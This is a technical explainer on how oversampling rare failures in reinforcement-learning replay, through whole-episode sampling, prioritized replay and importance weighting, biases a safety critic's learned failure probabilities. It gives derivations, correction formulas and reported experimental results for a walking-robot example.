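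Probability theorists call this change a Doob transform, or Doob's h-transform. According to *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021), the function in the ratio may be any positive function whose value at each state equals its average over the next states. Here g meets this condition because h does. The chance of falling from a tilt is the average of the chances at the tilts that can follow it. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the transformed process produces the same trajectories you would get by running the original process and keeping only the runs that meet a condition.

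Rose and colleagues stop at the transition probabilities. The learned failure probability, derived here, takes two more steps. Call it U(s). Bootstrapping on the oversampled episodes makes U(s) the average of U(s′) under the altered probabilities:

U(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × [g(s′) / g(s)] × U(s′),

where U is 1 after a fall and 0 after a safe finish. Multiplying both sides by g(s) shows that the product g × U averages over the next states in the ordinary way, without any distortion. After a fall this product is r, because g is r and U is 1, and after a safe finish it is 0. A quantity that averages in the natural way and ends at r or 0 must equal r times the failure probability. Therefore g(s)U(s) = rh(s), and

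U(s) = rh(s) / (1 + (r − 1)h(s)).

The inflation formula is the same as for a classifier, so dividing the odds by r corrects it exactly. Drawing whole episodes should also avoid the divergence described earlier if training uses all their steps equally, because the data are then what a robot would produce if it moved with the altered probabilities, and TD learning is on-policy for that imaginary robot.

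The result relies on the Markov property: the next state contains everything relevant to the rest of the episode. The proof in *D-DOIT* (2026), which uses a Doob transform to adapt generative models without retraining them, relies on the same property. If the critic's input includes the robot's tilt but not the wear in its knee joint, the past contains relevant information that the current state lacks, and the cancellation is only approximate. A time limit on episodes has a similar effect unless the state includes the time left.

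The extra draws must also cover the whole episode. If the engineer oversamples only the final step of each episode, the critic learns 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.357 = 0.0036 for a caught foot, and dividing the odds by 5 gives 0.0007. Methods that replay only the last stretch before a failure could have the same problem.

### Episode sampling in practice

Evaluators deliberately use a very large r. As r grows, the ratio g(s′) / g(s) approaches h(s′) / h(s), and in the limit every simulated episode ends in a fall. In the chain, a caught foot would then always lead to a tilt, since 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.001 = 1. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, train a simulated adversary towards this limit and use importance weights to recover the true probability. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, they needed about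 8,900 steps, compared with 78,300 for plain Monte Carlo sampling. Corso and colleagues express the same limit as a rule for choosing disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements. The rule multiplies the natural probability of each disturbance by the failure probability after it and divides by the failure probability before it.

Training methods often sample by episode as well, usually without undoing the effect. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* stores whole episodes in separate buffers for successes and failures, and the share of each batch that comes from failures can vary with the episode number. If that share is one half, r is 99 when failures make up 1% of the stored experience and 999 if they later make up 0.1%. A critic that trains while r is changing has no single r to divide by, so the engineer would have to keep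 r constant until the estimates settle.

Oversampling successes produces the opposite error. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a method for robots that succeed in only 2–5% of their early attempts. The method draws 20% of each training batch from a buffer of successful episodes. If 5% of the transitions in the main buffer come from successes, successes make up 24% of the batch, so a transition from a success is six times as likely to be drawn as one from a failure. When half the attempts succeed, that ratio falls to 1.5.

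In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) found the same bias in hindsight experience replay, which takes an attempt that missed its goal and trains on it as if the place the robot reached had been the goal. The critic therefore rarely trains on accidents that keep the robot from reaching its training goal. They prove that this relabeling multiplies each transition's probability by a ratio of future-goal probabilities, which has the same form as g(s′) / g(s). In one of their examples, a robot could take a short path through an area with a 75% chance of stopping it. Hindsight replay overvalued that path, and the robot succeeded less often than one trained by ordinary Q-learning.

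Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, sample recorded episodes more often if they earned a high return. They prove that this is sound if the environment is deterministic, and they use two actions to show the problem with randomness. One always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. If the weighting keeps only returns above 0.8, the second action appears to be worth 1.

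Their actual weighting is softer but still strong. It is proportional to exp(return / α), with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and α set to 0.1 for two of their three algorithms. An episode with the best return is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn as one with the worst, so the coin flip would still look almost certain to return 1. Their methods nevertheless beat uniform sampling on at least 80% of their datasets, and they report gains in some random environments too. A policy can improve by imitating the best episodes even if their values are wrong, but a safety critic needs accurate values.

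Some critics are trained without bootstrapping, so the question doesn't arise for them. Ju and colleagues label each state by whether the robot stays up over a fixed number of steps (25, or half a second, worked best). Their critic is therefore a classifier, and the odds formula would apply if the sampling ratio were the only distortion. But the loss gives an unsafe state less weight the earlier it comes before the fall, so the effective ratio varies. The loss also penalizes certain changes between successive estimates, and the final output averages only the more pessimistic members of a group of critics. Dividing by a single r can't correct for all of this, so recalibrating on natural data would be safer.

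### Where the episode correction fails

The result for whole episodes assumes that the critic is undiscounted, measures only failure, and evaluates the policy that produced the data. Many real critics break at least one of these assumptions, so we also derive formulas for those cases here.

**Discounting.** Discounting makes a distant fall count for less than an immediate one. *Recovery RL* gives a practical reason to do it: with too high a discount factor, the risk spreads so far through the critic's estimates that safe and unsafe states are hard to tell apart. Let V be the true discounted value. Repeating the derivation gives g × U = rV, but g still depends on the undiscounted probability h, because the engineer drew each episode according to whether it ended in a fall and not according to when. The learned value is therefore

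U = rV / (1 + (r − 1)h).

Suppose a state leads to a fall with probability 0.5, about 100 steps later, and the discount factor is 0.99. A fall that far away is discounted to about 0.37, so V is about 0.18. With r = 999, the critic learns 0.37 instead. Dividing the odds by 999 to correct for this gives 0.0006, about 300 times too low. When r is very large, the critic's output reflects only how soon a fall would come if there were one, not how likely a fall is.

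The engineer can recover V by training a second, undiscounted critic on the same data. Dividing that critic's odds by r gives the odds of h, and then V = U × (1 + (r − 1)h) / r. When r is large, a small error in the second critic's output can cause a large error in V. In the example, the second critic should output 0.999. If it outputs 0.998, the estimate of h drops from 0.5 to 0.33 and the estimate of V from 0.18 to 0.12.

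Engineers often want to estimate a new policy's failure probability from episodes collected under an old one. Suppose a tilting robot can take a short step, after which it falls half the time, or a wide step, after which it falls 1% of the time. The old policy took the short step 90% of the time, and the new one always takes the wide step. If a caught foot still leads to a tilt with probability 0.1, the true probability of falling after a caught foot under the new policy is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

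The old policy fell after 45.1% of its tilts, so drawing its failing episodes five times as often also oversamples tilts. In the training data, a caught foot leads to a tilt with probability 0.24 instead of 0.1. The critic learns 0.048 for the wide step, and dividing the odds by 5 correctly gives 0.01. But for the caught foot it learns 0.24 × 0.048 = 0.0114, and the same correction gives 0.0023, more than twice the true risk of 0.001. With r = 999, the corrected risk is 0.0082, eight times too high. The terms no longer cancel because the weights in the data depend on the old policy's h, while the critic bootstraps from estimates for the new policy.

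Training on newer data reduces the mismatch. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains its safety critic from a smaller buffer that follows the current policy more closely, because this seemed to estimate failure probabilities better in practice. However, a small buffer holds few failures, which is why other methods keep failures in long-lived buffers.

Many agents use a single critic for both the task reward and the cost of failure. Suppose a robot earns 10 for finishing a crossing and loses 100 if it falls. From a state with a 1% risk of falling and no other way to fail, the true value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If the engineer oversamples falls by a factor of r = 5, the learned risk is 4.8% and the learned value is 4.7. A state from which the robot never falls but finishes only 47% of its crossings in time also has a learned value of 4.7, which is correct. So no formula that uses only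 the learned value and r can recover the true value of both states.

The engineer can avoid this problem by estimating failure separately, training the reward critic on natural data and the safety critic on oversampled episodes. Only the safety critic then needs correcting. *Recovery RL* also separates the two, but its purpose is to give the task and the avoidance of danger separate policies. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward value and the punishment value separate replay buffers. In a three-room maze, separate buffers produced a much more structured map of the punishment values than a shared buffer did, and left the reward values largely unchanged. A clearer map helps an agent steer away from danger, but the engineer still has to correct the punishment values before reading them as probabilities.

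The table gives the results for a caught foot, whose true risk is 0.001, with r = 5.

| What the engineer oversamples | Learned value | After dividing the odds by 5 | What restores the true value | Origin of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs, with a table of values | 0.001 | 0.0002 | Nothing to correct | Standard property of TD learning |
| State-action pairs, with a limited model | Depends on the model, and may diverge | Unreliable | No general formula | *TD Convergence* and *Selective Credit Assignment* |
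| Dangerous outcomes at every step | 0.0456 | 0.0095 | Importance weights at each step | Derived here |
| Whole failing episodes | 0.00498 | 0.001 | Dividing the odds by r | Transition formula from Rose and colleagues, learned value derived here |
| Whole episodes, with discounting | rV / (1 + (r − 1)h) | Wrong, badly so when h and r are large | A second, undiscounted critic | Derived here |
| Whole episodes from an old policy (the wide-step example) | 0.0114 | 0.0023 | Data from the new policy | Derived here |
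| Whole episodes, with reward and failure in one value | A mixture of both | Meaningless | A separate safety critic | Derived here |

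## Prioritized replay, where the learning error sets the sampling rate

Prioritized replay samples transitions with a large TD error more often, so it oversamples unexpected falls without the engineer choosing a sampling ratio. The bias still follows a simple formula, but there is no single ratio r to divide the odds by, because the ratio depends on the critic's estimate, which differs between states and changes during training.

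### The 2015 algorithm

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) gives every transition i in the buffer a priority p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where δ_i is the TD error from the last time the agent trained on that transition and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the priority above zero. A new transition has no TD error yet, so it enters with the highest priority seen so far.

1. It draws a batch, picking transition i with probability P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α.
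2. It gives each drawn transition an importance weight w_i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions, and divides all the weights by the largest one.
3. It computes the new TD errors, multiplies each by its weight and updates the network.
4. It stores the new errors as the priorities of the transitions in the batch.

The exponent α controls how strongly a transition's error affects its chance of being sampled. At α = 0 sampling is uniform, and at α = 1 a transition with twice the error is sampled twice as often. The exponent β controls how much the weights correct for this oversampling, from no correction at β = 0 to full correction at β = 1.

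Suppose the critic estimates a 1% chance of falling from some state. If the robot falls, the error is 0.99, and if it doesn't, the error is 0.01. With α = 0.6, a recorded fall from this state is about 16 times (99^0.6) as likely to be drawn as a recorded recovery. With β = 0.4, the weights reduce this by a factor of 3, so each fall still counts about 5.2 times as much as it should.

Schaul and colleagues knew that prioritized replay changes the values the critic converges to. They raise β linearly from 0.4 at the start of training to 1 at the end. They tolerate the early bias because they consider unbiased updates most important near convergence. Before that, the policy, the states it visits and the bootstrapped targets are all changing anyway, so they hypothesize that a small bias does no harm. This is reasonable if only the final policy matters, but less reassuring if a safety critic already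 decides which actions to block while the robot is learning, because its estimates would be biased for most of the run.

Prioritized replay became popular because of its results on Atari video games. Adding it to DQN, the standard deep agent of the time, raised the score in 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The results are now mainly of historical interest, and they come from a single training run per game. They also could not have revealed much bias, because the bias arises only when outcomes are random, and Schaul and colleagues describe the environments they investigated as nearly deterministic.

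"Prioritized Experience Replay" also includes a small test on imbalanced classification. The experiment removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4, then trained one network with prioritized sampling (α = 1, β = 0) and no information about the imbalance. On a balanced test set, this network did almost as well as one trained with 100 times the weight on the rare digits. Prioritized sampling can thus oversample rare classes without using information about which classes are rare.

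The formulas have changed little since. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adapts the method to language models, gives the same sampling rule and weights for the standard version, with β rising to 1.

### Squared error becomes a higher power

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that prioritized replay is equivalent, on average, to uniform replay with a different loss. The argument takes three factors. Training on squared error pushes an estimate in proportion to its error δ. Prioritized sampling multiplies the average push by something proportional to |δ|^α, and the weights multiply it by something proportional to |δ|^(−αβ). The combined push is proportional to

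δ × |δ|^(α(1 − β)),

which is the push that uniform sampling would give with the loss |δ|^(2 + α(1 − β)). At β = 1 the power is 2, as it should be. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 it is 2.36, and with β = 0 it is 2.6.

The average minimizes squared error. A higher power penalizes large errors more, so the best estimate moves towards the outliers, which are the failures when failures are rare.

A higher power in the loss also helps explain why the method learns fast at first. Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, studied the case α = 1 and β = 0, where the loss is cubic. They proved that when errors are large, the cubic loss can shrink them sooner than squared error. In their example, 1,000 training examples each start with an error of 2, and the cubic loss reduces the total error faster from 2,000 down to 570. Its advantage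 disappears as the errors get small.

### What this does to a rare failure

Fujimoto and colleagues stop at the loss, but it takes only one more step to find the failure probability the critic learns. Let h be the true probability of a fall on the next step and V the critic's estimate. The error is 1 − V after a fall and V otherwise. The estimate settles where the upward pushes from falls balance the downward pushes from recoveries:

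h(1 − V)^(1 + α(1 − β)) = (1 − h)V^(1 + α(1 − β)).

Dividing one side by the other and taking logs gives

logit(V) = logit(h) / (1 + α(1 − β)).

Prioritized replay therefore divides the log odds by a constant, whereas oversampling failures at a fixed ratio adds a constant to them. For a true risk of 0.001, the log odds are −6.91. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the critic learns −6.91 / 1.36 = −5.08, a risk of about 0.0062. With β = 0, it learns −6.91 / 1.6 = −4.32, a risk of about 0.013. The same result holds for a critic trained with log loss, because the gradient of that loss with respect to the log odds is the same error.

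The table uses α = 0.6 throughout. The last column shows the result of dividing the odds by 6.2, the right factor for a risk of 0.1% when β = 0.4.

| True risk | Learned, β = 0 | Learned, β = 0.4 | Learned with β = 0.4, odds divided by 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.62% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 0.54% |
| 10% | 20% | 17% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 80% | 83% | 45% |

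With prioritized replay, the model overestimates small risks and underestimates large ones, much as people do when they weigh the odds of a gamble. When the true risk is 90%, the surprising outcome is a recovery, so the method oversamples recoveries. Dividing by a constant therefore can't correct the estimates at both ends of the table.

Multiplying the logit by 1 + α(1 − β) corrects the inflated probability. Platt scaling and temperature scaling can both estimate this multiplier from naturally distributed data. The multiplier shrinks as β rises. Halfway through the usual schedule, β is 0.7, and a critic that has kept up with the changes in β estimates a 0.1% risk at 0.29% before this correction.

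This repair is exact only for a critic that is one step from the outcome. With bootstrapping, the distortion happens at every step and is worse for small risks. The robot from the earlier example has a risk of two in a million at each of its 500 steps, or 0.1% for the whole crossing. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the critic learns a risk of about 65 in a million per step, which adds up to 3.2%. Multiplying the final logit by 1.36 brings this down only to about 1%, still almost ten times too high. A fixed sampling ratio of 5 raised the estimate only to 0.5%, and dividing the odds by 5 corrected it. Prioritized replay inflates the estimate far more because its sampling ratio grows as the risk per step shrinks. A network that shares its weights between steps will not follow this arithmetic exactly, but its error should be in the same direction.

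Limiting the range of priorities limits the bias. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025), which uses prioritized replay partly to sample rare critical failures more often, keeps all priorities between 0.01 and 10. Errors in a failure probability never exceed 1, so in a safety critic with these limits, a fall could have at most 100 times the priority of a recovery. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, this inflates the odds by a factor of at most about 5.2. For estimates below 1%, the inflation is always at this cap, so the bias is again a constant factor that the engineer can divide out.

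### Changing the loss instead

If prioritized sampling raises the power of the loss, an engineer can start with a lower power. Fujimoto and colleagues do this in LAP (loss-adjusted prioritized replay). LAP uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, and gives every transition with an error below 1 the same priority. The paper also tests PAL, which samples uniformly and builds the effect of LAP into the loss.

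On Humanoid, the hardest of their simulated robot tasks, the base agent scored about 6,440, and adding ordinary prioritized replay lowered this to 5,630. LAP scored 7,860 and PAL 8,270. PAL did as well as LAP on all the robot tasks, so they conclude that the gain there came from the change of loss and that the sampling itself contributed little. On Atari, LAP beat ordinary prioritized replay in 9 of 10 games, but PAL did worse than ordinary prioritized replay in 6, so the choice of transitions mattered there.

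LAP offers little to a safety critic. If the critic outputs probabilities, every error is below 1, so every transition has the same priority and LAP is the same as uniform replay. If the engineer scales the reward so that a fall counts as 100, LAP does oversample falls, but its Huber loss reduces the influence of outliers, which here are the falls, by more than the sampling adds. At α = 0.4, the value Fujimoto and colleagues use for PAL, the upward and downward updates for a true risk of 0.1% balance at an estimate about 16 times too low.

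Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof give a similar warning about the Huber loss when sampling is not prioritized. A reward of 100 that arrives 1% of the time is worth 1 on average, but minimizing the Huber loss gives an estimate of about 0.01. They therefore train with squared error and change which outcomes the agent replays.

### Choosing the situation and choosing the outcome

Their September 2026 paper gives formulas for the difference between replaying a situation more often and replaying some of its outcomes more often. Group the stored transitions by state and action, and let u_i = p_i^α be the weight of transition i in the draw. If s_g is the sum of these weights in group g and S is the sum over the whole buffer, then

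P(group g) = s_g / S  and  P(transition i, given group g) = u_i / s_g.

The choice of group directs training towards situations the critic handles badly, which is the purpose of the method. Within the group, each of the n_g transitions should be sampled with probability 1 / n_g, but prioritized replay samples those with larger learning errors more often.

Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 stumbles with the same state and action, one of which ended in a fall, and the critic's estimate is 0.62%. With α = 0.6, the fall has a weight of about 1 and each recovery about 0.047, for a total of 48. The replay buffer samples these stumbles about 12 times as often as 1,000 steps of steady walking with errors of 0.0001, which is a sensible use of training time. But the fall gets 2.1% of the stumble draws when it should get 0.1%.

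Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof propose three fixes that keep the choice of group and change what happens next.

- SAMPLE uses the prioritized draw only to pick a group, then trains on a transition drawn evenly from that group.
- AVG trains on the average of the targets in the group, or of a few of them drawn at random.
- MODEL counts how often each complete outcome (reward, next state and whether the episode ended) occurred in the group, and draws an outcome in proportion to its count.

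In the example, all three methods would still sample the stumbles 12 times as often, and the critic would train on falls at their recorded rate of 0.1%. Their weights depend only on the group, so they do not favour one outcome over another, even with β below 1. AVG gives a less noisy target than SAMPLE, but averaging more transitions did not consistently improve learning. MODEL needs a table of outcomes for every exact state and action. SAMPLE needs the least computation, and they consider it the most practical.

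### How much the fixes help

The simplest test, OutlierBandit, has one state and two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 2. The risky one gives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 1. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof trained agents with ten random seeds at each of 16 combinations of α and β.

The log-odds formula predicts that combinations of α and β will fail when α(1 − β) exceeds 0.18, because the critic then estimates the 1% chance as more than 2% and rates the risky action higher. The table compares this prediction with the average payoff over training.

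| α(1 − β) | Combinations | Predicted value of the risky action | Payoff with prioritized replay | Payoff with SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 8 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.93 to 1.98 | 1.97 to 1.98 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.71 and 1.87 | 1.97 and 1.98 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 6 | 2.8 to 9.1 | 1.00 to 1.34 | 1.97 to 1.98 |

The formula also gets the size of the bias about right. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, it predicts that sampling alone will raise the average target for the risky action by 6.1, and that the weights will reduce the increase to 2.3. The measured increases were 6.2 and 2.4.

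Raising β during training, as the 2015 algorithm does, lets the agent recover. With α = 0.6, α(1 − β) falls to 0.18 when β reaches 0.7, halfway through the run. An agent that took the risky action until then and the safe one afterwards would average about 1.5, close to the 1.59 that prioritized replay averaged. Uniform replay and all three fixes averaged 1.97. Every method had learned the safe action by the end, which supports the original argument that the bias is temporary, but the agent using prioritized replay misjudged the risk for about half the run, which is a long time.

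TwoChains is similar, with a safe route that gives a reward of 1 after eleven steps and a risky one that gives 80 with probability 0.01 after two. The routes are worth nearly the same, so a very small bias can reverse the choice. When α(1 − β) was 0.18 or more, prioritized replay got an average reward between 0.80 and 0.83, roughly what it would get by always taking the risky route. SAMPLE did better than prioritized replay by 0.128 at α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and the difference was 0.001 at β = 1.

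The rare outcome was a prize in both of those tests, but in FrozenLake it is an accident, which is closer to the walking robot's situation. An agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid of ice, moves in its intended direction 99% of the time, and gets 100 for reaching the goal and −300 for falling into a hole. Without importance weights, an agent that already knew the correct values would train toward values up to 50 points too low for some moves next to a hole. Under the usual schedule for β, agents with prioritized replay reached the goal in 62% of evaluation episodes late in training, compared with 86% for uniform replay, 87% for SAMPLE and 88% for MODEL.

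These results are noisier than the others. With fixed exponents of α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, SAMPLE's average score was 21 points higher than prioritized replay's, but the confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from −6 to 48. At α = 1 and β = 1, SAMPLE's average was about 10 points lower. It also lost points on average at every setting with α = 1, which suggests that favoring some groups too strongly is harmful in itself.

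The last test uses MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof changed the training rewards so that each positive reward had a 2% chance of dropping by 30 and otherwise rose slightly, which kept the average the same. Exact states seldom repeat in these games, so they grouped transitions by action and by a short code that a separately trained network produced from each screen. The table shows the average score over training, measured on the original games.

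| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

SAMPLE rescued prioritized replay from collapse in four games, but it was not reliably better than uniform replay in any of them and was clearly worse in Freeway. The experiments used learning rates chosen on the unmodified games, so part of the collapse may reflect settings that did not suit the new rewards. The case for SAMPLE is strongest for an engineer who already needs prioritized replay. In the bandit and TwoChains tests, keeping β at 1 did about as well as SAMPLE.

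Forming the groups is the hard part for a real robot. No two stumbles produce identical sensor readings, and if every group has only one member, SAMPLE is the same as ordinary prioritized replay. A coarse code creates larger groups, but it may mix stumbles on dry and wet tiles, which have different risks.

### Old priorities and rescaled weights

The power formula gives the intended sampling rates only if every priority is up to date, but the agent updates only the priorities of the transitions it has just drawn. Suppose a recovery was stored with an error of 0.006, and the critic's estimate for that state has since risen to 0.3. The recovery's error is now 0.3, but its stored priority is still 0.006, so with α = 0.6 the agent draws it about ten times too rarely. The agent therefore undersamples the transitions that would lower the estimate.

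Evidence is mixed on how much it helps to refresh priorities more often. Pan and colleagues fitted a small network to a noisy wave and found that prioritized sampling worked much better when they refreshed all the priorities after every update. They found the same on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, recomputed every priority at regular intervals on a chain of 50 states and saw no benefit with neural networks. In a later test on four control tasks, including Mountain Car, a version that refreshed priorities every 10 steps and avoided duplicates within a batch was no better than uniform replay over 100 runs. Schaul and colleagues suggest a remedy that takes less computation: raising a transition's priority the longer it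 goes without a replay.

Old priorities do not bias the average update when β = 1. Each transition's weight is the inverse of the probability the agent used to draw it, so the weight cancels that probability even if the priority was out of date. This is a good reason to raise β early if anyone will read the critic's output as a probability.

Dividing the weights by the largest one in the batch weakens this guarantee. The theorem assumes that the divisor is the largest weight in the whole buffer, which is the same for every batch, but many implementations use the batch's own maximum because it takes less computation. A batch of only surprising transitions then keeps weights close to 1, although those transitions should count for little. With a batch of one, every weight is 1 and β has no effect. The problem was small with batches of 32 in OutlierBandit, where Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof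 measured a bias of 2.43 with rescaling and calculated 2.36 without it.

### Priorities that ignore noise

A large TD error can mean that the critic is wrong or only that the outcome was unlikely. Schaul and colleagues noted in 2015 that the error is a poor guide for sampling when there is randomness that learning can't remove, and later methods try to separate critic error from this randomness.

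Panahi and colleagues' method, EPER, trains a second model to predict the average TD error for each state and action, and uses that prediction as the priority. It gives equal priority to a fall and a recovery that follow the same stumble, so in principle it avoids the distortion within groups. EPER stayed accurate on a noisy chain where simple prioritized replay did not. On Cliffworld, a grid in which stepping off a cliff incurs a large penalty, agents using uniform replay sometimes collapsed late in training, and agents using EPER collapsed less often. But neither EPER nor any other prioritized variant consistently beat uniform replay in control tasks.

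Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, compare how much the agent could still learn with how noisy the outcome is. Their priority is

p = ½ log(1 + E / A),

where E is the uncertainty that more learning could remove and A is the randomness that would remain. They estimate both with ten models that each predict a whole distribution of returns. In a test with five actions that had the same average reward but different amounts of noise, ordinary prioritized replay kept returning to the noisiest action. The new priorities did almost as well as priorities based on the true error, which an agent cannot normally know. On 57 Atari games the method had a higher median score than ordinary prioritized replay, including a version with the same ten models, though with only three runs per game. The extra models made training about 12% slower on a graphics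 processor and 60% slower on an ordinary one.

The method does not solve the problem for rare failures, because E includes the squared distance between the estimate and the single recorded outcome. Suppose all ten models agree on the correct risk of 0.1%. A fall still has an E of about 1, and a recovery has an E of about one in a million. With A at 0.001, the formula gives the fall about 6,900 times the recovery's priority, compared with about 1,000 times under TD error. The five-action test could not have revealed this problem, since its buffer held only one transition per action. A is also hard to measure, because each model represents the distribution of returns by a list of evenly spaced quantiles, and a 0.1% chance of falling shows up in that list only if it has more than 500 entries.

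Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof suggest combining the two approaches, using noise-aware priorities to choose the group and an even draw to choose the outcome, but they have not tested the combination.

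## Correcting the update itself with importance weights

Prioritized replay changes its sampling rates as the critic's errors change. If the engineer sets the rates instead, the exact importance weight for each outcome is easy to calculate and apply at every bootstrapped update.

### Simulated accidents

The accidents that Frank and colleagues simulate do not depend on the agent's actions, so the engineer can raise their probability from its known value ε to ε̂ and leave everything else alone. An accident then gets the weight ε / ε̂, and any other outcome gets (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂). The weight w multiplies only the target:

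V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(R + γV(s′)) − V(s)].

The three-step chain from caught foot to tilt to buckled knee to fall is a good test. Each dangerous outcome had a true probability of 0.1, and oversampling raised it to 5/14, or 0.357. Without weights, the critic's estimate for a caught foot was 0.0456. The weights are 0.1 / 0.357 = 0.28 for a dangerous outcome and 0.9 / 0.643 = 1.4 for a recovery. Recoveries have a target of zero, so they add nothing to the average:

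- buckled knee: 0.357 × 0.28 × 1 = 0.1
- tilt: 0.357 × 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.01
- caught foot: 0.357 × 0.28 × 0.01 = 0.001

All three values are correct. The sampled probability times the weight always equals the natural probability, so any other value of ε̂ between 0 and 1 would give the same averages.

The weights are accurate only if the engineer's value for ε is, and errors compound along the chain. An engineer who put the probability of each dangerous step at 0.2 would get 0.008 for a caught foot, eight times the true risk. Frank and colleagues have in mind measured rates, such as how often the links in a computer network fail. The failure rate of a knee motor would also qualify. The probability that a stumble turns into a fall would not, because it depends on the robot's posture and next action, and an engineer who already knew it for every state wouldn't need a critic.

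Transitions in a replay buffer are easier to handle, because the stored frequencies can replace ε. If 1 of 10 recorded buckled knees ended in a fall and the sampler picks that fall 5 times in 14, the weights are again 0.28 for the fall and 1.4 for the other outcomes, which restores the frequency in the buffer.

Frank and colleagues evaluate a fixed policy. *FIRE*, the paper on backup servers, extends the method to Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best action in each state while the policy is changing. Its algorithm, ImRE, adjusts the accident rate according to the current estimates, so the sampling probabilities and the weights both change during training. Each sampling probability times its weight still equals the true probability, so the average update is the one that ordinary Q-learning would make in the real system. The paper uses this to prove that ImRE converges to the optimal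 values, as long as ε̂ stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, which keeps the weights bounded.

In the ImRE simulations, servers fail in 1% of time steps. With nine possible locations and a cost of 15,000 for an unprotected failure, a version of the algorithm learned a value of about −15 for keeping a backup on a different server, compared with −75 for having no backup and −81 for putting the backup on the same server as the original. Ordinary Q-learning with failures at the natural rate had a higher average cost than ImRE because it learned a poor backup policy. Both methods reach the same optimum in theory, so the gap reflects how slowly ordinary Q-learning learns about failures.

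### How often to simulate an accident

Any ε̂ gives the right average, but some values make the updates much noisier than others. Frank and colleagues let the algorithm choose. It splits the value of each state into a part T that comes from accidents and a part U that comes from everything else, and it sets

ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|).

Suppose a robot earns 10 for finishing a crossing and loses 100 for an accident, which has a 1% probability. Then T is 0.01 × (−100) = −1 and U is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the rule simulates accidents 9.2% of the time. The table shows the variance of the weighted target at this rate and three others.

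| Simulated accident rate | Variance of the weighted target |
|---|---|
| 1% (natural) | 120 |
| 9.2% (the rule's choice) | 40 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 90% | 902 |

Sampling accidents as often as uneventful steps is no better here than leaving their rate alone, and sampling them even more often is much worse, because most of the value comes from uneventful steps, which the sampler then draws rarely and has to weight heavily.

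For a critic that estimates only the probability of failure, uneventful endings have a value of zero, so U is zero and the rule raises ε̂ to its limit. If every sampled buckled knee ended in a fall, each fall would have a weight of 0.1 and the target would always be exactly 0.1, with zero variance. Even if only 5/14 of them ended in a fall, the variance would be 0.018, compared with 0.09 at the natural rate.

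Weighting only the target suits a critic that predicts failure probability, because most of its targets are zero, but it suits a reward critic less well. If every outcome of a state is worth 10 and the critic already predicts 10, a weight of 1.4 raises the target to 14 and creates an error of 4. Multiplying the whole TD error by the weight has the same average effect and keeps the error in this example at zero.

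Bootstrapping also keeps the weights small, because each update uses only one. A method that scores whole episodes multiplies the weights of all their steps. At a simulated accident rate of 50%, an uneventful step has a weight of almost 2, and 500 of them multiply to about 10^150. Corso and colleagues note that earlier adaptive methods for estimating rare events scale poorly to long horizons, and they reduce the variance by combining samples from several sampling distributions. Frank and colleagues and *FIRE* both offer versions with eligibility traces, which speed up learning by passing each error back to many earlier states. But the traces also multiply weights across steps, so they bring back some of the problem.

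### Event Tables

Event Tables, a replay method by Kompella and colleagues, stores every transition in a default table and gives each event, such as reaching a doorway, its own table. Whenever an event occurs, the agent copies the last τ transitions into that event's table. The engineer chooses the events and the share of each batch drawn from each table. In one three-room maze, τ was 200, and each batch drew 50% of its transitions from the default table, 20% from the doorway table and 30% from the goal table.

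Without the history, the sampler would favour only the step into the goal, and the values of earlier states would still improve at the uniform rate. Kompella and colleagues prove that Q-learning needs fewer samples with event tables if the events lie on the best policy's route and the histories are long enough to connect. The guarantee does not cover falls, which are not on that route, but they still suggest using bad outcomes as events because a neural network may otherwise forget them.

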